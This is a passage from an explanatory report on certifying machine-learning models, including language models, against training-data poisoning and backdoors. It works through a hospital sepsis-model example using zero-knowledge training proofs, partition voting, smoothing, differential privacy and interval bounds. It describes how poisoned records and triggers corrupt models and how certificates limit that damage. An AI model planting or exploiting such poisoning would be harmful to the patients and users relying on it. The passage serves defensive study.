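A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier show a buyer that a computation was correct without revealing the private data that went into it, such as patient records. It requires neither a trusted chip nor a trusted checking program. The supplier first publishes a commitment to the data and the starting weights, a fingerprint that prevents later changes. It then writes every training update as a set of equations and proves that the committed data and weights satisfy all of them. The buyer can check the proof quickly.

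The proof covers every update, so even one undeclared document would invalidate it. It is therefore much stronger evidence than a random sample of updates. It still depends on the supplier writing the equations correctly and the hospital using the exact weights the proof covers.

Proving how a model was trained is slow. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), early practical systems could handle little more than logistic regression, a very simple model. A later one, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes for each update of VGG-11, an image classifier. Recent systems handle much larger models by proving only low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights fixed. Xia and colleagues report that one such system takes two to four minutes to prove each update for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, around a thousand times as long as the update itself.

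At that rate, a hospital could prove a fine-tuning run of 500 updates in 17 to 35 hours on one graphics processor, plus the time to make the commitments. That is practical for a medical model. If the same ratio held for pretraining, proving a one-month run on the same hardware would take 83 years.

A proof of fine-tuning also leaves the original model unchecked. If a hospital downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on verified records, the proof will be valid and the backdoor may remain. The same is true of Liu and Sharma's chain, which starts from whatever weights the trainer loads.

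For models like the sepsis alert, proofs may be more practical. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents zero-knowledge training for XGBoost, a popular method for data in tables. Hospitals that can't legally share patient records with an auditor have the most to gain. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that goes further. The supplier commits to a dataset and a model, proves that the model was trained on that dataset, and can then use more proofs to answer an auditor's questions, such as how many records came from one hospital.

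Buyers should check what a "proof of training" actually proves. Liang and colleagues' system has that phrase in its name and handles the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model in 131 seconds, but it is that fast because it leaves training out. The supplier commits to a finished model before the auditor picks the test questions, so the supplier can't tune the model to the test. The supplier then proves the model's score on those questions. This makes the score trustworthy but doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored model can also score well.

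### Authentic data can still be false

Even if every hospital in the consortium signs its records and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the model learned from those records alone, the clerk's 50 altered records are still in the training set with a valid signature from the hospital. So are the symptoms that recruits invented in Abtahi and colleagues' scenario.

The NSA guidance makes a similar point about content credentials, which are signed notes attached to a photograph or other file to show who made it and how they edited it. The credentials help people judge whether a file is authentic, but can't prove that what it depicts is true.

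A trusted source can also lose control of its systems before it signs. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into a software company's product while the company was building it. The company signed the product as usual, and customers' signature checks passed. Intruders in a hospital's records system could likewise tamper with training data before the hospital signs it.

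Web text usually has no signer. A public dataset that lists web addresses can include a hash for each page, which exposes any page that someone has replaced since. But the agencies acknowledge that a new crawl has no earlier approved version to compare with. The developer can hash and sign the crawl, but this proves only that the text hasn't changed since the developer collected it, not that it was free of poisoned comments at the time.

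For web-crawled data, the agencies suggest trusting only material that appears on many different websites. That would stop an attacker who controls one site, but it would do less against the automated comments that Graf and colleagues studied, which an attacker could post on thousands of sites. The agencies advise organisations that can't vet web-crawled data properly to avoid it for now. A hospital that wants a modern language model can hardly do so, because nearly all such models learn from web text.

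### Suspects, removal and counting

Provenance records still help narrow the search when something goes wrong. If the sepsis model starts missing cases among dialysis patients, the developers can retrain it twenty times, leaving out a different hospital each time. If the problem disappears only when they leave out one particular hospital, investigators can start with that hospital's 2,500 records instead of checking all 50,000. Those records may not be poisoned, since the hospital might simply treat unusual dialysis patients.

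Good records let developers repair the damage from poisoned data. If a hospital discovers that somebody misused a clerk's account for six months, a ledger of signed changes shows which records that account added or changed. The developers can remove those records and retrain the model. If they also tracked which data went into each model, they can find every other model trained on those records. Without such a ledger, they might have to discard everything the hospital contributed or keep using a model they no longer trust.

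Provenance allows a mathematical guarantee to be based on the number of bad sources instead of the number of bad records. The certified radius in the earlier example is 12 records, so it doesn't cover a hospital that replaces all 2,500 of its records. If the consortium can prove which hospital supplied each record, and splits the training by source, that attack counts as a single change. A guarantee against one bad hospital then covers all of its records, however cleverly someone has altered them.

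Counting sources works only if an attacker can't easily create new ones. A guarantee that counted each web account as a separate source would offer very little protection, because one attacker can set up thousands of accounts. Counting hospitals would be safer, because it would be very hard to set up a fake one with a convincing history of patients.

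## How can a vote among separately trained models give a guarantee?

Provenance records can show that a hospital supplied a record, but not that the record is true. Another approach is to limit the influence of any false training data. The consortium's developers could divide the 50,000 records into groups, train a separate sepsis model on each group and let the models vote on every patient. Poison in one group corrupts only the model trained on it, so it can't change the advice if the winning side leads by enough votes.

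Levine and Feizi turned this idea into a proof with a method called Deep Partition Aggregation. The proof works for any kind of model, including neural networks, and makes no assumption about what poison looks like. Even an adaptive attack that evades a filter therefore can't break the certificate, as long as it stays within the certified radius.

### From a vote margin to a certified radius

The developers choose the number of groups, k. A hash function turns each record's contents into a large whole number, and the remainder after dividing by k gives the record's group. The developers train one model on each group, and the answer with the most votes wins. A fixed rule settles ties, which go to "alert" in the sepsis example.

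Suppose an attacker inserts or deletes one record. That record belongs to a single group, so the other groups contain exactly what they did before, produce the same models and cast the same votes. At worst, the one affected model switches from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes. After r insertions or deletions, the gap has narrowed by at most 2r. The certified radius is therefore half the original gap, rounded down:

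r = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t)) / 2⌋

Here n_c is the number of votes for the winning answer c, and the maximum is over every other answer c′. t is 1 if c′ wins a tie with c, and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose there are 50 groups, and 38 models vote "alert" for a patient while 12 vote "no alert". The radius is (38 − 12) / 2 = 13. Thirteen insertions or deletions could at worst bring the vote to 25 each, and a tie still produces an alert. If the 38 votes were for "no alert", a tie would reverse the advice, so the radius would be (38 − 12 − 1) / 2 = 12.5, which rounds down to 12.

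The certificate also covers backdoors, because it applies to any input, with or without a trigger. If a patient's record contains the trigger and the vote is 38 to 12, the models would have given the same advice without the attacker's 13 records.

### What the proof depends on

A record's group must depend only on the record itself. If the developers assigned records to each group in turn, a single record inserted at the start would push every later record into the next group and could change all 50 models. A rule that used the total number of records would have the same flaw. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by the number of groups.

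An attacker who knows such a rule can choose which group a poisoned record joins. The certificate already accounts for this, because it assumes that every change lands where it does the most harm. But real attacks often need several poisoned records in the same group. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) therefore recommends giving each pixel a random weight to make the groups harder to manipulate.

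Training must also be deterministic, meaning that the same records always produce the same model. With a fresh random seed, retraining on an untouched group could change its model's vote, and the proof would fail. Levine and Feizi sort the records in each group into a fixed order and use the group's number as its random seed.

Altering a record counts as two changes because it can move the record to another group. The old group loses a record and the new group gains a false one, so two votes may switch. If the hash uses only details that the attacker can't change, an altered record stays in its group and counts as one change. Levine and Feizi use a version of this method for attackers who can change only labels.

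### Counting hospitals instead of records

A radius of 13 records does not protect against a corrupt hospital. The hash spreads the hospital's 2,500 records over all 50 groups, about 50 in each, so the hospital could influence every vote. Even the clerk's 50 altered records could end up in every group.

The consortium can instead train one model per hospital, so that each hospital's records can change only one of the 20 votes. If 15 models vote "alert" and five vote "no alert", the radius is (15 − 5) / 2 = 5 hospitals. Any five hospitals could replace all 12,500 of their records without changing the advice.

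The proof is the same as before, except that distance is now measured in hospitals. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) states the general condition for the guarantee. The attacker may corrupt any kind of object, even objects that depend on one another, as long as the group each object is assigned to does not depend on the other objects. The paper groups links between data points, but grouping each hospital's whole contribution also meets the condition.

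Abtahi and colleagues assumed that one institution is compromised and the rest are honest. An "alert" needs only 11 of the 20 votes to be certified against that attacker, and a "no alert" needs 12, so only the closest votes would go uncertified.

Certifying by hospital works badly when an attacker's false records are spread across many hospitals. The recruits in Abtahi and colleagues' scenario, who describe invented symptoms at real appointments, could visit all 20 hospitals. A company that supplies transcription software to every hospital could also reach the training data of every model. The 50 hashed groups give a better guarantee against a few false records scattered across the consortium. The developers could train both sets of models, but each certificate would apply only to the advice of its own set.

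Either way, each model learns from much less data. Suppose that, as in the earlier test example, 5% of patients in the training records developed sepsis and 0.2% were dialysis patients who developed it. A single model trained on all the records would have 2,500 cases of sepsis to learn from, including 100 in dialysis patients. A model trained on one hospital's records would have 125, including five in dialysis patients, and a model trained on a hashed group would have 50, including two. Each hospital model has more data than a hashed-group model, but it learns from only one hospital's patients and equipment and may vote badly on patients from elsewhere.

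### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested their method in 2020 on three standard image collections: MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (39,209 German traffic signs in 43 classes). The median radius is the number of insertions to and deletions from the training data at which half of all test images are still correctly classified and certified.

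| Dataset | Groups | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

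More groups mean more votes, so each poisoned image affects a smaller share of them. With k groups, the largest possible radius is k/2, which requires the models to be unanimous. But more groups also leave each model with less data, which makes it less accurate and splits the vote. Digits are so easy that a model trained on 50 images is right 77% of the time, and the vote corrects most of the remaining errors. Photographs are harder, and on CIFAR-10, going from 50 groups to 250 raised the largest possible radius from 25 to 125 but lowered the median radius from 9 to 5. With 1,000 groups, the vote was wrong on more than half the images before any attack, so there was no median to report.

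Using more groups can certify more images against larger numbers of changes, an advantage the median does not show. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports a rerun on CIFAR-10 in which 50 groups certified 46.4% of images against ten changes, compared with 44.3% for 250 groups. Against 20 changes, 250 groups certified 34.0%, compared with 19.4% for 50 groups.

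Nine images out of 50,000 is only 0.018% of the data, and far fewer than the few hundred poisoned records a buyer should worry about. The guarantee for digits does cover that many, but reading digits is much simpler than predicting sepsis.

The results are far better if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share what they learn from the unlabelled images, which the attacker can't have altered. On CIFAR-10, a vote among 1,000 models had 89.02% accuracy and a median radius of 392 changed labels. A hospital that trusts its own measurements but pays an outside company to label them could use this version.

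The loss of accuracy is clearer on larger and harder datasets. Wang and Feizi used ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single model was right 52.53% of the time, a vote among three models 35.92%, and a vote among 16 models 18.29%. The 16-model vote therefore lost about two-thirds of the single model's accuracy, and even if all 16 models agree, its certificate covers at most eight images inserted among the 1.28 million.

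Accuracy fell less on an easier task. When an answer counted as right if the correct category was among 100 guesses, accuracy fell from 97.03% with one model to 83.17% with 16. Wang and Feizi made the 16 networks narrower because each had less to learn, and training them all took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large one. Classifying the 50,000 test images, however, took about six to eight times as long.

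They suggest choosing k by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples that one model needs for acceptable accuracy. The sepsis developers could train a model on one hospital's 2,500 records and test it on patients from the other nineteen. If it does nearly as well as a model trained on all 50,000, the vote will lose little accuracy. If it does badly, the vote may do somewhat better than the single small model, but the developers shouldn't assume it will.

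### Bagging and overlapping groups

Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on its own random sample of the data, so one record can appear in several samples. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved that bagging also resists poisoning. Small samples rarely contain a poisoned record, so a few poisoned records can affect only a small share of the models.

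Random sampling gives limits close to those for separate groups. Levine and Feizi calculate that if an attacker changes 200 of 60,000 labels, 15.4% of random samples of 50 will contain at least one changed label. With 1,200 fixed groups of 50, the attacker can affect at most 16.7% of the groups.

However, the exact guarantee for bagging requires a model trained on every sample that could be drawn. Developers can train only some of these models and must estimate how the rest would vote, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. They can keep this chance to 0.1% for a fixed set of test cases, but Wang, Levine and Feizi point out that errors accumulate as a deployed model handles more cases. A hospital would probably prefer a certificate without that chance of error.

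On MNIST, Jia and colleagues used bagging to certify 91.1% of test images against an attacker who could modify, delete or insert 100 examples. Partitioning into 1,200 groups certified 92.1% against 100 insertions or deletions, but only 86.5% against 100 modifications, because each modification counts as a deletion and an insertion. On CIFAR-10, partitioning certified more than 46% of test images against ten insertions, while bagging certified less than 40%. So bagging can be the better choice when the attacker alters existing records and the task is easy.

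Wang, Levine and Feizi introduced Finite Aggregation, which uses overlapping groups without assigning data at random. The developers split the data into k × d small parts, copy each part into d different groups, and train a model on each of the k × d groups. With k = 50 and d = 32, there are 1,600 models, each still trained on about a fiftieth of the data, and each record helps train 32 of them.

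The advantage comes from how those 32 models vote. If 20 vote "alert" and 12 vote "no alert", an attacker who wants to suppress the alert gains nothing by changing the 12. One poisoned record can therefore narrow the gap by at most 40 votes, since each switched vote changes the gap by two, whereas a proof that didn't use the votes would have to allow for 64. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of images certified against ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The largest gains on the three datasets were between three and five percentage points, and the method required 32 times as much training.

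Overlap also matters for collective certificates, which cover a group of predictions at once. Chen, Li and colleagues calculate these certificates for bagging in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022). They also replace bagging's random sampling with a hash, which limits how many models any one record can influence.

### Better use of each vote

When there are more than two possible answers, some models vote for neither of the top two, and the original method ignores them. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model must choose between the two leaders, which usually widens the gap between them. With 250 groups on CIFAR-10, the models trained in about three hours, compared with 47 for a version of Finite Aggregation, and the run-off certified more images against large attacks. The run-off would not help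 the sepsis alert, which has only two possible answers.

For their best results, Rezaei and colleagues also improved the voters. They trained 32 networks per group from different random starting points and averaged them into a single voter. With 50 groups, the run-off and averaged voters together certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 20 changes, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation. Most of the improvement came from the averaging, since adding the run-off to the averaged voters never gained more than 3.7 points on that dataset. The size of the improvement is puzzling, because the figure was only 27.5% with 16 networks per group, and on traffic signs going from 16 to 32 changed almost nothing.

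Another refinement drops the assumption that one poisoned record is enough to flip a model. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand, then find the fewest changes that would reverse the vote. In the 38-to-12 example, an attacker has to flip 14 models to suppress the alert. If flipping each model takes at least five changed labels, the attacker needs at least 70, and the certified radius rises from 13 to 69.

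On CIFAR-10, the median certified number of changed labels was 219 with ten groups and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the medians were 356 with 12 groups and 82 with 1,200. In some tests, a single model trained on all the data did better than any vote. These results suggest that when the models are robust, splitting the data into hundreds of groups can weaken the guarantee.

The absolute numbers are less impressive than the comparison. Levine and Feizi had already reached a median of 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 in 2020, though they needed 1,000 models. The newer calculation is also exact only for an idealised network of infinite width. Its main results cover only changes to labels, so a hospital that fears false laboratory values can't rely on it.

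In experiments, one poisoned record is rarely enough to corrupt a model. Wang and Feizi found that voting weakened backdoor attacks that used far more poisoned images than any certificate covered. They argue that these attacks need a certain number of poisoned examples, so they get weaker when a dataset shrinks, even if the poisoned share stays the same. Souly and colleagues' work supports this explanation, since they found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage. If 250 poisoned documents are spread across 20 groups, each model trains on only about a dozen.

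### How far could any method go?

In 2022, the year they introduced Finite Aggregation, Wang, Levine and Feizi also proposed a limit on all defences in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjectured that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to answer a particular case correctly, no defence with a training set of N examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

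Suppose the right advice for a patient differs between two possible worlds, and the training records in those worlds are alike except for a share δ. A learner must see roughly 1/δ records before it is likely to find one that distinguishes the worlds, so the number of records it needs, n, is at least about 1/δ. An attacker who changes a share δ of the N training records can make one world's data look exactly like the other's, and then no method can tell which advice is right. This takes δN changes, or about N/n when δ is close to 1/n.

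The researchers proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks: matching ready-made clusters to their labels, memorising unrelated facts, and classifying data in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution around its own centre. It remains unproven for realistic tasks.

If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The developers can split N training examples into N/n groups of n and train a model on each. If most of the models are right, the certified radius is a fixed fraction of N/n.

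For the sepsis model, suppose 1,000 records are enough to learn the right advice for a typical patient. N/n is then 50, and a radius of 13 is a sizeable share of that. But n differs from patient to patient. If advice about dialysis patients takes 10,000 records to learn, N/n is only five. The advice that takes the most records to learn is therefore the easiest to attack. The limit applies to an attacker who can insert and remove records anywhere, so it doesn't rule out a guarantee against five corrupt hospitals.

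The formula leaves two ways to raise the limit. One is to collect more data. Souly and colleagues found that more clean data did little to protect a single model, but in a vote the extra data can form more groups. The other is to use training methods that need fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tried this with data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed half as much data for the same accuracy, and the vote could tolerate roughly twice as many poisoned images. On traffic signs, it could tolerate more than three times as many.

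### Certificates for language models

A pretrained language model needs few examples to learn a new task, which makes it a promising candidate for voting. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* reports the largest certificates so far for language models. The researchers took 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing among 150 software tools, divided them into 500 groups of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each group.

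The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median test request, an attacker would have to make at least 249 insertions or deletions to get the assistant to call a different valid tool. This certificate is large enough to matter, because 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack to succeed in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. However, the certificate doesn't guarantee that the chosen tool is correct. The models were often nearly unanimous, and with 67% accuracy, some of those near-unanimous votes must have been for the wrong tool.

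Free text is harder to certify than a choice from a list because each word affects the ones after it. The models vote on one token, add the winner to the text, and vote on the next. A guarantee for a whole passage is only as strong as the guarantee for its weakest token. The researchers tested this on preference tuning, the part of post-training that uses comparisons between better and worse answers. With 20 groups and a model of 1 billion parameters, the vote guaranteed that an average of 6.1 tokens would stay the same after one change to the data, and 0.5 tokens after nine. A run-off helped because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, but the average for nine changes was still less than one token.

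For medical advice, a guarantee that no word changes is stricter than necessary. "Give 5 mg" and "Administer 5 mg" are equally safe, but the hospital needs to rule out "Give 50 mg". The researchers therefore also certify that an attacker can't produce a specified harmful output. Producing a specific output takes more poison than just changing the answer. Suppose 60 of 100 models recommend drug A, 30 recommend drug B and 10 recommend drug C. An attacker could tie B with A by switching 15 votes, but would have to switch 25 to tie C with A. The same model could resist a specified harmful text for an average of 20.8 tokens against one change and 9.2 against nine. The hospital has to list the harmful outputs in advance, which is easy for a few dangerous doses but impossible for every kind of bad advice.

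Actual attacks were much less effective than the certificates allow for. The researchers poisoned a tenth of the preference data to inject a target such as Tesla into a model's answers. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and at most 5.7% against the 20-model vote, which could never certify more than ten changes.

Delay is the main practical problem. When the 500 models ran one after another on a single graphics processor, choosing a tool took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel on enough processors could remove the delay, but the hardware would cost more. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made the vote about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median attack needed only 163 changes.

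The certificates also cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models began as copies of the same pretrained model, so poison in that model could change every vote.

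## What other ways are there to prove a limit on the damage?

Voting limits the damage by confining each record to one group, but each model then learns from only a small share of the data. Two other kinds of proof let a model learn from all 50,000 sepsis records. The developers can add enough randomness to training that a few records barely affect the outcome. Or they can calculate a range that contains every model an attacker could have produced, and check whether all the models in that range give the same advice.

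### Flipping labels at random

Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing Randomized Smoothing for Pointwise Certified Defenses to Data Poisoning Attacks*, applies randomised smoothing to training labels. Developers make many copies of the training data, flip some labels at random in each copy, and train a classifier on each. The final prediction is the classifiers' most common answer, and the larger its lead over the next most common answer, the more changed labels it can withstand.

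This works because the random flips obscure the original labels. Suppose the developers flip each label with a probability of 40%, and the attacker changes one patient's label from "sepsis" to "no sepsis". That patient then has the label "sepsis" in 40% of the copies, rather than the 60% expected without the attack. Any particular copy is therefore at most 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely with the attack as without it. Because the developers train the classifiers only on the copies, the attack can raise the chance of any given advice by a factor of at most 1.5. If the attacker changes r labels, the limit is 1.5ʳ.

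Suppose 90% of the classifiers advise an alert for a patient and 10% advise none. To suppress the alert, the attacker must raise that 10% to 50%, a factor of five. Three changed labels can't do this, since 1.5³ is about 3.4, but four might, since 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. A more careful calculation that accounts for how rarely the most extreme copies occur raises the certified radius from three labels to ten.

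The drawback is that the noise makes many labels wrong. If 2,500 of the 50,000 patients had sepsis, flipping 40% of all labels leaves about 1,500 correct "sepsis" labels alongside 19,000 false ones. Less noise makes the classifiers more accurate but shrinks the radius. According to Sosnin and colleagues, Rosenfeld's certificates also work only for linear models, which compute a weighted sum of a record's values, and only against attacks on labels.

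### Adding noise to the measurements

Developers can protect the measurements in a similar way, by adding random noise to every value in every training record. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the winning answer is safe as long as

√(Σ‖δᵢ‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here ‖δᵢ‖ is the size of the attacker's change to record i, pA and pB are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With shares of 90% and 10%, the right-hand side is 1.28σ.

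Suppose the developers rescale every measurement so that its standard deviation among patients is 1, and add noise with the same standard deviation. The clerk could then alter 50 records by up to 1.28 / √50 ≈ 0.18 each without changing the advice. A hospital could alter all 2,500 of its records by up to 0.026 each. So the certificate covers small changes to many records but not invented patients, and it requires noise as large as the real differences between patients.

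To certify a model against a backdoor, the developers must also add noise to the new patient's data, and the trigger has to be small enough for the noise to hide it. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) points out that smoothing certificates are typically tied to one kind of corruption, such as a fixed trigger. A buyer would have to guess the kind of attack in advance.

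### Borrowing a guarantee from privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Developers usually achieve it by limiting the size of each record's gradient and adding noise to every update. Sosnin and colleagues give the standard definition. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes S, the training procedure M must satisfy

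P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The smaller ε is, the less any one record matters. The factor e^ε corresponds to the 1.5 in the label example. δ allows for a small chance of failure, and the calculation is simplest when δ is zero.

This property also limits poisoning. Let pA be the chance that training on the data in hand produces a model that gives answer A for a certain patient, and pB the chance that it produces one that gives answer B. An attacker who replaces k records can be thought of as making k separate replacements, each of which changes any probability by a factor of at most e^ε. Afterwards the chance of A is at least e^(−kε) · pA, and the chance of B is at most e^(kε) · pB. A is still the likelier answer if the first number is larger than the second, which means that

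k < ln(pA / pB) / (2ε)

With pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 2.197 / 0.2 = 10.99, so replacing any 10 records does not change the most likely answer.

The sepsis alert does somewhat better because it has only two possible outputs. "No alert" needs 50% to win, so the alert is safe while e^(kε) × 0.1 is below 0.5, which holds for up to 16 records. Covering the clerk's 50 altered records would require an ε below ln(5) / 50, or about 0.032. Covering a hospital's 2,500 would require an ε below 0.00064, and the model would probably learn very little with that much noise. At ε = 2, which Sosnin and colleagues use in one of their privacy examples, the bound doesn't cover even one record. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise differential privacy without having any certified protection against poisoning.

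A small δ has little effect. If δ is 0.00001 and ε is 0.1, δ adds about 0.00016 to the upper limit on the probability of any outcome when ten records are replaced.

A bigger difficulty is that the guarantee covers the most likely answer across all the models that random training could produce, while a hospital normally receives only one of them. If 10% of training runs produce a model that misses this patient, the hospital may have such a model even if nobody poisoned the data. To use the certificate, the supplier has to train many private models, have them vote, and estimate pA from the votes, which adds a small chance of error. Sosnin and colleagues also warn that private training can have discriminatory effects. In the consortium, it would probably harm small groups such as dialysis patients, because the noise can easily obscure their few records.

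### Tracking every model the attacker could produce

Abstract Gradient Training, which Sosnin and colleagues published in final form in 2026, starts from the known initial value of each parameter. At each update, it calculates the lowest and highest values that each parameter could take under any permitted change to the data. The final ranges contain every model the attacker could have produced, and if they all give a patient the same advice, that advice is certified. The method doesn't depend on random noise, and its guarantee is certain provided the attacker cannot influence the starting parameters, the order of the records or the training settings.

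A model with one parameter, θ, shows how the calculation works and where it goes wrong. The model predicts θ as the risk of sepsis for every patient. It learns from four patients, two with sepsis (label 1) and two without (label 0). The loss for a patient with label y is ½(θ − y)², so the gradient is θ − y, and the average gradient is θ minus the average label. Training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.4, and the attacker may change one label.

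The true average label is 0.5, and the attacker can lower it to 0.25 or raise it to 0.75. After the first update, θ therefore lies between 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. The attacker can reach both ends, so this range is exact.

The second update starts from somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible gradient is 0.1 − 0.75 = −0.65 and the highest is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. To be safe, the method combines the lowest θ with the highest gradient, and the highest θ with the lowest gradient:

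- lowest new value: 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08
- highest new value: 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.56

No attack can produce either value. To get 0.08, θ would have to be 0.1 at the start of the update and 0.3 inside the gradient, and it can't be both at once. Each new interval is as wide as the old one plus 0.4 times the width of the gradient's interval, so the intervals can only grow. In real training, by contrast, each update pulls θ back towards the average label.

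| Updates | Clean model | Range the attacker can reach | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.16 to 0.48 | 0.08 to 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.04 to 0.83 |

Suppose the model advises an alert whenever the risk is above 0.05. After two updates, the whole interval is above that threshold and the alert has a certificate. After three, the interval extends below zero and the alert loses its certificate, although no attack could have pushed θ below 0.196.

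In a real network, the method passes intervals forward through each layer to bound the outputs, then backward to bound the gradients, which makes the final bound looser still. For each parameter, the method assumes that the attacker poisoned whichever records affect that parameter most, although the same poisoned records must account for the changes to every parameter. It also assumes that the attacker can make the full number of changes in every batch. If the attacker can insert records with any content, a single record's gradient could be enormous, so the developers must clip every number in it to between −κ and κ. The n inserted records can then add at most nκ to the gradient sum for any parameter.

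### What interval bounds can certify

The calculation typically less than doubles the training time. Sosnin and colleagues compared it with voting on a handwritten-digit task where the attacker can change only labels. They used a linear model with 32 inputs, and the certificates took a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours for a vote among 3,000 models. But the vote gave stronger guarantees in every case they tested. The interval bounds could beat Rosenfeld's smoothing when the attacker changed only a small number of labels.

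They also ran tests on medical images, using a public collection of about 97,000 retinal scans. They first trained a small network to separate normal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out scans that showed drusen (deposits under the retina). Then they fine-tuned the network's last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them with drusen, and assumed that an attacker might have tampered with the drusen scans.

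The certified accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before fine-tuning with up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans. A hospital could use this threshold to decide whether to train on doubtful data. If it is confident that fewer labels are wrong, fine-tuning can't make its model less accurate on those test scans. This guarantee no longer held when the attacker could instead alter the images, changing each pixel by a little over 0.02 in about 500 scans.

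The result is less useful against backdoors. Even with no poisoned training data, a trigger that changed each pixel by 0.009 brought certified accuracy on triggered scans below 50%. The certificate also assumes that the original network was clean, and it covers only two passes through the fine-tuning data. Sosnin and colleagues found that more parameters weaken the bounds, and that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes. Their bounds worked well for a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicted household electricity use, even when every record in a batch of 10,000 could be slightly wrong. The sepsis model's table of measurements is more like that task than like image recognition.

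### Solving the updates exactly

The bounds in the toy example are too wide because the calculation treats one unknown, θ, as two. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) avoids this by writing each update as an optimisation problem in which θ has the same value wherever it appears. A solver then finds the lowest and highest values each parameter can take. In the toy model, the second update would give 0.16 to 0.48, which is the true range. The bounds can shrink as well as grow, and the guarantee is still certain.

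Lorenz and colleagues tested the method on the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, with 369 training records and 30 measurements per record. The method covers an attacker who shifts every measurement in every training record, but only by very small amounts. Its certified accuracy was 94% for shifts of up to 0.001 and 51% for shifts of up to 0.01. An earlier interval method achieved 83% and 38%.

One experiment used a health survey of 714 adults over 50 and a model that predicts how often each person sees a doctor. Some people hadn't answered the question about mental health, so the researchers allowed each missing answer to be any valid one. About 70 of the 71 test predictions stayed the same whatever the missing answers were. When the researchers allowed for people overstating their mental health by one grade, about 65 stayed the same. Nobody attacked this survey, but a hospital could use the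 same calculation to find which advice could change because of ordinary gaps and biases in its records. The model was weak, with an accuracy of 56.3% before any allowance for errors.

The solver has to find a minimum and a maximum for every parameter at every update, which is slow. On 100 artificial data points, one pass through the data took 4.8 seconds for a network with 102 parameters and 27.7 seconds for one with 152. Interval bounds took about 0.014 seconds for the smaller network.

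Solving one update at a time still loses information between updates, because an interval for each parameter doesn't record which combinations of values occur together. Sosnin and colleagues measured this effect on a model with 10 parameters, trained for 14 updates on 128 artificial points, when an attacker could flip one label. The width in this table is the sum over all 10 parameters.

| Method | Total width of the bounds | Time |
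|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact, one update at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact, five updates at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact, all 14 updates together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Retraining with every possible flipped label showed that, for every parameter, some flip reached each bound in the last row. Intervals were about 22 times too wide, even in this tiny example. Solving everything together was faster than solving five updates at a time, but it soon becomes impossible on larger problems.

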